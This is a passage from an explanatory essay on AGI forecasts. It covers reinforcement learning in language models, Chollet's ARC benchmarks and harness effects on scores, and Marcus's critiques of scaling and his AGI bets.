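Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share its score, so a bad step in a successful answer gets as much credit as a good one. Sutton's TD learning is meant to avoid this problem. Patel also points out that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn roughly one bit from the outcome.

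The method still raised the model's average success rate per attempt from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. The model also began writing longer answers and going back over its own steps. But its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used some worked examples in training the finished R1.

R1-Zero's results support Sutton's view that RL is powerful, and Patel's view that it should start from a pretrained network. If all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that question. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 tokens, would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. The pretrained network was right often enough for RL to improve it, and the text it had learned from must have included many worked solutions.

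It is harder to tell whether RL gave the model new abilities or made it use old ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared RL-trained models with the base models they started from. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained models could.

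To see how this can happen, suppose the original network has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and RL raises that chance to 80% on seven problems in ten but reduces it to zero on the rest. The success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 56%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original network solves 99% of the problems and the RL model solves 70%.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 29.1 percentage points on a mathematics test from RL with correct rewards and 21.4 points from RL with random ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had. Models from other families mostly didn't improve with random rewards, which is a reason to be careful with any result based on Qwen alone.

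Two later papers found that RL does more. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can get some right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and the RL model then kept its lead however many attempts were allowed. Another LLM judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that LLM's accuracy. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles on which the starting model had failed every time. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already good.

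These studies suggest that short RL runs mostly sharpen what a model gained from pretraining, while longer, more varied runs can go beyond it. However, the studies used small or medium-sized models, and the largest developers publish little about their own training. The distinction between sharpening and going beyond pretraining may also matter less than it seems. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the network trained on human games assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to AlphaGo's most celebrated move. Most people are willing to call the move a discovery, even though AlphaGo selected it from options that network had already assigned probabilities.

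### Does this count as experience?

In their joint paper, Sutton and Silver quoted DeepSeek's result as evidence that the transition had started, but Sutton seems to have answered differently in the Patel interview, where he treated mathematics as a separate case. RL from verifiable rewards meets about half of Sutton's criteria. The model acts, has a goal, and learns from the outcomes of its own attempts rather than someone else's. But it works in separate episodes and stops learning when the training run ends. Patel adds, on Sutton's behalf, that the environments are "human furnished playgrounds" that teach skills somebody chose in advance.

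Some tasks give a model more feedback from the world than others. A model solving an equation gets none until the check at the end, while a model writing a program can run it and read the error message. Sutton said next-token prediction lacks this kind of response, which the model didn't produce itself. Coding agents are therefore closer to his idea of experience than the mathematical models he discussed with Patel.

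### Agents without human text

Systems that learn without any human examples have done best in games. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, and DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations. Outside settings like these, successful systems have nearly always learned partly by imitation. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example in mathematics, started from a pretrained language model and about 100,000 human proofs, then generated a hundred million of its own. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best professionals, first learned from recordings of human games.

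Silver is now trying to do without any of this. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Three of the six "cofounders" who joined had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that the company will run on Google's cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

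Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, promises a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge for itself, without pretraining or imitation, in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, it faces the objection Sutton himself made to Sequoia, that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world. Javed also complained that human engineers have to keep repairing simulations. But real experience arrives slowly, and a machine that starts with no knowledge may need an enormous amount of it.

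Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's Keen Technologies. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, its goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can run on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts today, but he thinks better hardware and the right algorithms could make the agent possible in five to ten years. Sutton hopes for "massively superior" continual deep learning within a couple of years, by about 2028.

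As far as public reports show, neither company had presented a trained agent by early October 2026. Javed expects the first results to be worse than those of existing systems, because a new paradigm needs time to catch up, and he thinks this is why the large laboratories won't try it. He may be right about the laboratories, but if weak early results are expected anyway, outsiders would learn very little from a poor Oak Lab result in 2027 about whether Sutton's approach works.

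## What did Chollet predict, and what did the ARC tests show?

Chollet has done more than the other four to make his view testable. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, he published a set of puzzles that most people find easy and that he hoped no machine could solve by memorising. Language models did very badly on them until late 2024. They have since caught up on the first two versions of the test, and on the third when they can keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

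### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure a program's intelligence by its skill at tasks such as chess or video games. They took skill as a sign of intelligence because a person who plays chess well must have learned it. A program that plays well may have learned very little, because its developers can "buy" skill by writing in what they know or by supplying unlimited training data.

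He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out weights and averages, the contribution of one task is

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

for a system that reaches a set level of skill. $P$ is the part of the solution that the system had built in, and $E$ is the relevant information it picked up in training. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, measures how much of the solution the training examples leave out. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent (provided nobody built the strategy into it).

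Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet admits that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. Chollet doesn't claim that it does, and offers the definition as a useful guide for research.

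### Two ways to solve a puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, began with 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for testing. Chollet kept 200 of the test puzzles private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its output, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule, choose the size of the missing output grid and fill it in. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though the original rules allowed three tries. In one puzzle a diagonal line grows until it bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the answer is the shape that appears most often.

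The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects still exist when something covers them. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, though Patel doubted that the online workers who took the test were typical.

Here is a puzzle much simpler than a real ARC puzzle, with single-row grids. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell. In the demonstrations, 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 1, 2 2 0 becomes 0 2 2, and 5 6 0 becomes 0 6 5. The new input is 3 0 4.

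A solver that has seen many mirror-image puzzles can recognise another one and answer 4 0 3 immediately. Chollet thinks plain LLMs work like this, storing millions of small programs and fetching whichever one fits the prompt.

A solver without that memory can write down possible rules and run each of them on the demonstrations.

| Rule | 1 0 0 | 2 2 0 | 5 6 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift everything two cells right | 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 5 |
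| Slide everything to the right edge | 0 0 1 | 0 2 2 | 0 5 6 |
| Mirror the row | 0 0 1 | 0 2 2 | 0 6 5 |
| **Correct output** | 0 0 1 | 0 2 2 | 0 6 5 |

Only the mirror rule fits all three demonstrations, so the solver applies it to 3 0 4. Without the third demonstration, the sliding rule would also have fit, and the solver might have answered 0 3 4.

If the puzzle combines familiar steps in a new way, such as mirroring the grid and then recolouring the largest shape, the first solver has nothing to fetch. The second can still find the answer by trying longer programs, but the number of possible programs grows rapidly with length. Chollet says ARC researchers typically use 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150, there are 22,500 programs of two steps, about 500 million of four steps and 11 trillion of six.

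### Program synthesis guided by deep learning

Chollet's proposed successor to the LLM is program search guided by neural networks. One network would predict the most likely next steps, and another would estimate whether a half-finished program was worth continuing. If the first network could narrow 150 choices to five at each step, only 15,625 six-step programs would remain.

Chollet thinks neural networks and program search make up for each other's weaknesses. Training a network takes a lot of data, but calculus always gives the direction in which to adjust it. Program search can find a general rule from two examples, but it uses nearly all its computation on wrong programs. Networks could also supply some of the building blocks for programs, so the system wouldn't depend on a short list written by hand.

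In January 2025, after leaving Google, Chollet founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software firm Zapier, to build such a system. The two had already launched ARC Prize, which runs the tests and offers money for solutions that their authors make public.

### "Pretty skeptical"

When Patel asked in June 2024 why the largest LLM of the following year wouldn't do well on ARC, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% at the time. He said it might happen, but that one would have to look at how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He agreed that if a model reached 80% without training that anticipated the test, LLMs were "quite possibly" on track for AGI.

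Six months later, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The first run made six attempts at each puzzle, and the second made 1,024. Both generated about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts rather than longer ones.

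ARC Prize currently estimates that the two versions cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person costs about $5. The estimates have changed several times because OpenAI hadn't set a price for the model. According to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, ARC Prize first listed the cost of running the cheaper version on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677. It now lists $66,772, which looks left over from an earlier revision. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize says it now uses, the same run would have cost about $8,900.

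Chollet had some possible excuses. OpenAI had trained this preview version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. That was only about 300, and his own 2019 rules let solvers use all 400, but OpenAI gave no further details, so it may have used other similar material. The preview also never went on sale. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's tests. No model on general release seems to have reached 80% by June 2025. Chollet could also have said that o3 wasn't an LLM, which is a question for a later section.

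He mostly didn't make excuses. In ARC Prize's report he wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" needed updating. "Pretty skeptical" was a mild forecast anyway. His more serious mistake was to expect that reasoning would be the hard part to add. (Another forecast from the interview, that there would be more software engineers in five years' time, falls due in June 2029.)

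### Was o3 searching for programs?

Chollet explained o3 as a search through programs written in ordinary language. Each chain of thought describes the steps for solving a puzzle, and the model tries many chains, presumably guided by an evaluator. By this account, OpenAI had built something close to what he had been recommending. He acknowledged that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked.

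Chollet saw two important differences between o3 and his own design. o3's programs were sentences, so it couldn't run them to see whether they worked, and another model had to judge them. It also relied on reasoning that human experts had written out, so it couldn't teach itself to write programs the way AlphaZero taught itself chess.

Neither limitation lasted long for models of this kind. A month later, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning using only reinforcement learning after pretraining. Newer models can also write real code and run it.

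Chollet also concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything", arguing that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. That supports claim (a), that scaling up pretraining is not enough. But o3's gains, like o1's, seem to have come from RL and longer written reasoning, and the underlying network was still a transformer. The result therefore counts against the stronger claim (b), at least as Chollet argued for it in 2024.

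### Small specialist models

Much smaller models have also done well on ARC. The best result before o3 that Patel mentioned was 35%, from Jack Cole's 240-million-parameter language model. Cole pretrained it on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little further on each test puzzle's demonstrations before it answered. Chollet says such a model scores only 1% or 2% without the second step. He regards this extra training as a shallow kind of program synthesis, because it combines building blocks that the model already has.

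The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer, then improves the draft and a record of its working by passing both through the same network repeatedly. She reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A similar earlier model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters and scored 40% and 5%. Both beat several LLMs thousands of times larger.

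But these models can do almost nothing else. They train on many altered copies of ARC puzzles, including the demonstrations from the test puzzles. Their scores show that ARC requires very little knowledge, as Chollet intended, but they don't show that a small recursive network could grow into a general system.

Program search can be cheaper still. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a 2026 program that uses no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They report that it solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.5% on the competition leaderboard, which they say is better than either managed alone. This supports Chollet's case for hybrids when computation is scarce. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, also finds that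 hybrids have done well, and that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost more than a thousandfold.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or give symbols a meaning that the solver has to work out. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it. The released o3 didn't get above 3%, and the best competition entry of 2025 reached 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both versions by July 2026.

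The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then get through several levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a model completes, it gets

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

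A model scores 1% if it takes 100 actions where the human took 10. At launch, that human was the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who needed 50% more actions than that player would score 44%, so an ordinary person would score below 100%. A model's score also isn't the share of levels it finished.

The table gives scores under ARC Prize's own test conditions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
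| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

### Why Astra has two scores

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software around it, called a harness, sends the information back. ARC Prize's Standard harness sends back only the notes the model writes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) argued that this lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI tripled the score by preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

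ARC Prize has since added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, that allows both. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, for $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

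Some harnesses make a score meaningless. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on a game it didn't know. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, preserves the model's own reasoning and gives no advice about particular games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, but that is the vendor's own figure.

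The number of actions Astra needed is more relevant to Chollet's definition. On 96% of levels, Astra at its highest reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people. It now says that was wrong for frontier models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

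ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to navigate, extended it when it met combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is very close to program synthesis guided by deep learning, with a language model as the guide. Chollet had told Patel in 2024 that adding a code interpreter to an LLM would be a legitimate way to tackle ARC.

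### Did Chollet move the target?

People often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. Chollet answered this charge in 2019. He argued that a fixed skill such as chess can't show that a machine is intelligent, because the intelligence may have been its programmers'. That is a good reason to dismiss chess programs. But he made an exception for a task that consists of learning many new tasks, and he designed ARC to be such a task, so he can't dismiss a high ARC score in the same way.

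Chollet's better defence is that he planned the changes early. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, long before o3, and it was a harder test of the same ability. ARC-AGI-3 does test new abilities, such as exploring and finding a goal, and its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. But Chollet had already called the original format too limited in his 2019 paper. He suggested letting solvers ask for new examples and scoring solvers by how much feedback they needed, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does.

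The next version of the ARC test may be harder to defend. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for regular people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Ordinary people don't find either easy, so a test of innovation could drop the requirement that tasks be easy for people. It would be closer to the very high bar that Hassabis sets.

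Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. A model took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and at most 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months if we count the Provider Adapter. Some of the difference is because few researchers had heard of ARC before 2024, but models are closing Chollet's "easy for people, hard for AI" gap faster than he can reopen it with new tests.

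One can reasonably object to reading these scores as measures of intelligence, because counting actions covers only the experience a model gets during the game, while Chollet's formula also divides by what it knew beforehand. Under his 2019 rules, systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, which would exclude every LLM. A low score is still informative, because the extra knowledge should have helped, but a high score is harder to interpret, and ARC Prize doesn't say in its report on Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. But if only failures counted, we couldn't use the test to tell whether models are improving, and Chollet said in 2024 what sort of success would impress him.

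No one has shown that ARC scores predict much about performance on other tasks. Chollet listed this among the test's weaknesses in 2019. GPT-4o was useful for many kinds of work though it scored 5% on ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid on the first version of ARC has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

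Chollet's recent public statements give conditions for AGI but no date. In spring 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months. ARC Prize's September report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that it is AGI, because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules. This assessment is very different from calling LLMs an off-ramp, if Astra still counts as an LLM.

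## What did Marcus predict about scaling, and did progress stall?

Chollet changed his assessment of language models as their scores rose, but Gary Marcus thinks the same progress shows that he himself was right all along. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning is a better ladder, but "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

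### The wall of 2022

Marcus made his best-known case eight months before ChatGPT, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His main target was the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. They had found that a network's error in predicting text fell smoothly as the network grew. With enough data, the loss of a network with $N$ parameters was about

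$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the network lowers the loss by 5%, and making it ten times larger lowers it by 16%.

Marcus objected that these curves are observations, not laws of nature. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He also thought the curves measured the wrong thing, because a network can get better at predicting words without understanding them. He cited DeepMind's tests of models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

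One of his examples came from tests he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold poured a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 completed the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus blamed such errors on neural networks' reliance on similarity to past examples, which fails when a case is unfamiliar. He has long made the same complaint about how networks handle compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole means from its parts and how they fit together.

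Marcus was right that the scaling laws are only observations, and few people would now disagree. Kaplan's formula also included diminishing returns from the start. Marcus was less accurate about timing, writing that deep learning "may already" be running into scaling limits. GPT-4, released a year later, was a large improvement, by most accounts mainly because of more pretraining.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus described the essay as being about the limits of pure scaling, but it also contained his prediction that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. That prediction would be wrong if a system made almost entirely of deep learning became trustworthy, even if pure scaling had failed.

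### What a hybrid looks like

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. A program given the rule $x = y + 2$ can work out $x$ for any value of $y$, including new ones, while a network trained only on examples has to estimate the answer from similar ones. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared LLMs to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, which is fast and automatic, and classical AI to the slower, deliberate System Two. He thought combining the two would get us only part of the way to AGI.

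Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, is a clear example. It has a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry, and a small language model. It might have to prove, for instance, that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC, but doesn't reach the goal.
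2. The language model suggests an addition to the drawing, the midpoint D of BC.
3. The engine finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C must therefore be equal, which completes the proof.

On harder problems the system repeats this loop many times. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because the engine takes every logical step. On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14 on its own, 18 with handwritten rules for choosing additions, and 25 with the language model.

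This is good evidence that a hybrid can outperform its symbolic component alone. But unlike most real-world problems, geometry has a compact set of rules that an engineer can write down. General language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad without a separate proof engine.

### The slowdown in pretraining

The best support for Marcus's view of scaling came in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman replied that "there is no wall".

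In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus looked back on the year and said that comments from industry insiders appeared to have confirmed his prediction. Much of this reporting relied on unnamed employees, but outsiders could check it after OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The table uses OpenAI's own figures from the launch and includes o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
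|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Price per million input tokens | $2.50 | $75 | $1.10 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, so pretraining hadn't stopped working. Factual accuracy improved too, although Marcus had expected size to do little for it, but the model still got more than a third of the questions wrong. A much cheaper model with more RL easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics, so a company could now get more for its money from RL than from more pretraining, at least on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

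The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 is weaker evidence. According to Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the release. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so it didn't test what a larger training run would do. The petition also doesn't measure ability. In the planning tests described earlier, GPT-5 solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1.

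By spring 2026 OpenAI had finished a new pretraining run, codenamed Spud, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that better pretraining made all the later steps easier. He was promoting the product, but the company evidently thought pretraining could still yield gains. The evidence from these years supports claim (a), that scaling up pretraining is not enough, much better than it supports the claim that progress stalled in general.

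### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple seemed to show that reasoning models also had a limit. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus wrote that the paper had all but destroyed the idea that these models reason reliably.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The others involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and had a simulator check every move.

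On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard puzzles. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their budget left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied within days, in a comment that named Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that a full answer for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which doesn't fit into the 64,000 tokens the models could write. Some models had said they were stopping to save space. When he asked them for a short program that would print the moves, they succeeded. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds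 three, yet these were counted as failures by the models. Lawsen later said he had meant the comment partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but both objections were sound.

Marcus answered that the models had already failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes only 255 moves. At perhaps ten tokens a move, that is about 2,500 tokens, so lack of space can't explain the failure. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later replicated the tests and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs, which supports Marcus. Their results support Lawsen on the river crossing puzzle, since models solved crossings with over 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

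The models still failed to carry out a long procedure exactly, but their sudden collapse is less informative than it seems, because the simulator rejected any answer with a wrong move. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would finish eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time, and 15 discs practically never. The failure also wasn't permanent, since later that year GPT-5 produced the valid 1,729-step plan described earlier, without using tools.

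### Did symbolic tools do the work?

By May 2026 the argument had moved on to METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed Anthropic's Claude Mythos completing 16-hour software tasks half the time. Marcus accepted that the model was very good at coding, but objected that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem. He predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online work an AI system can do.

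The objection to the 50% bar is fair, since Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. But Marcus also says the 80% curve has the same general shape. If so, the stricter standard delays each milestone by about three and a half doublings but doesn't prevent it. Nobody has comparable curves for 95% or 99%, so a barrier could still appear at those levels.

More contentiously, he says that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and calls this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, from September, Marcus (2026) said it was "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra builds symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3.

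Tools help, and Marcus recommended combining them with networks when many deep-learning researchers weren't interested. But in the Nautilus essay he also observed that virtually all software manipulates symbols. By that standard any LLM connected to a computer is a hybrid, so the prediction that hybrids would win was almost certain to come true. Astra also wrote its model of the game itself, as text, whereas DeepMind's engineers built the rules of geometry into AlphaGeometry. This supports both Marcus's belief that symbols are useful and his opponents' belief that a trained network can learn to use them.

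The rival account is that the networks themselves improved through reinforcement learning and scale. Researchers could test the two accounts by running an old model and a new one on the same tasks, each with and without tools. If the old model nearly catches up when it gets the new tools, Marcus is right. If the gap remains when neither model has tools, the network has improved.

Results so far mostly suggest that the gains come from the network. Scores on the planning tests, which allowed no tools, rose about twelvefold between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used ARC Prize's Standard harness, so the surrounding software can't explain that difference. The software explains much of Astra's headline result on the Provider Adapter, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also points out, but it does so by giving the model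 a better memory, which isn't much like adding a geometry engine.

This comparison would miss the effect of the automatic checkers that developers also use during RL, because a network keeps what it learns from them when the tools are off. If most of the progress comes from training with these checkers, progress should be much slower on tasks where no program can check the answer. Marcus expects this, with the best results in verifiable domains and "loads of problems" in open-ended work. Rapid improvement at writing novels or running a business would be evidence against his view.

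### The offers to Musk and the bet with Brundage

Marcus has twice said in advance what would count as AGI. In mid-2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet that AI would not be able to do three of five tasks in 2029 (*Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*). Others joined Marcus, and the offer rose to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). In 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do three of the five tasks. Musk never accepted the bet.

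Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet in December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by that date. The systems may have some tailoring to each task, at a cost of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, and a panel agreed by both men will judge. Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, odds that make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure. (Both have promised to give their full stake to charity whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity.)

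No panel has judged any of the tasks, so the last column gives a rough assessment.

| Task | Musk offer | Brundage bet | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and discuss its plot | Yes | Yes | Undecided; Marcus still doubted it in May |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Yes | Yes | Probably close |
| Cook in any kitchen | Yes | No | Not close |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | Yes | Length achieved, reliability not |
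| Put arbitrary proofs into formal language | Yes | Yes | Done for some major proofs |
| Write short biographies without inventions | No | Yes | Undecided; invented facts are the obstacle |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Very good on ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | In commercial use, reliability unproven |
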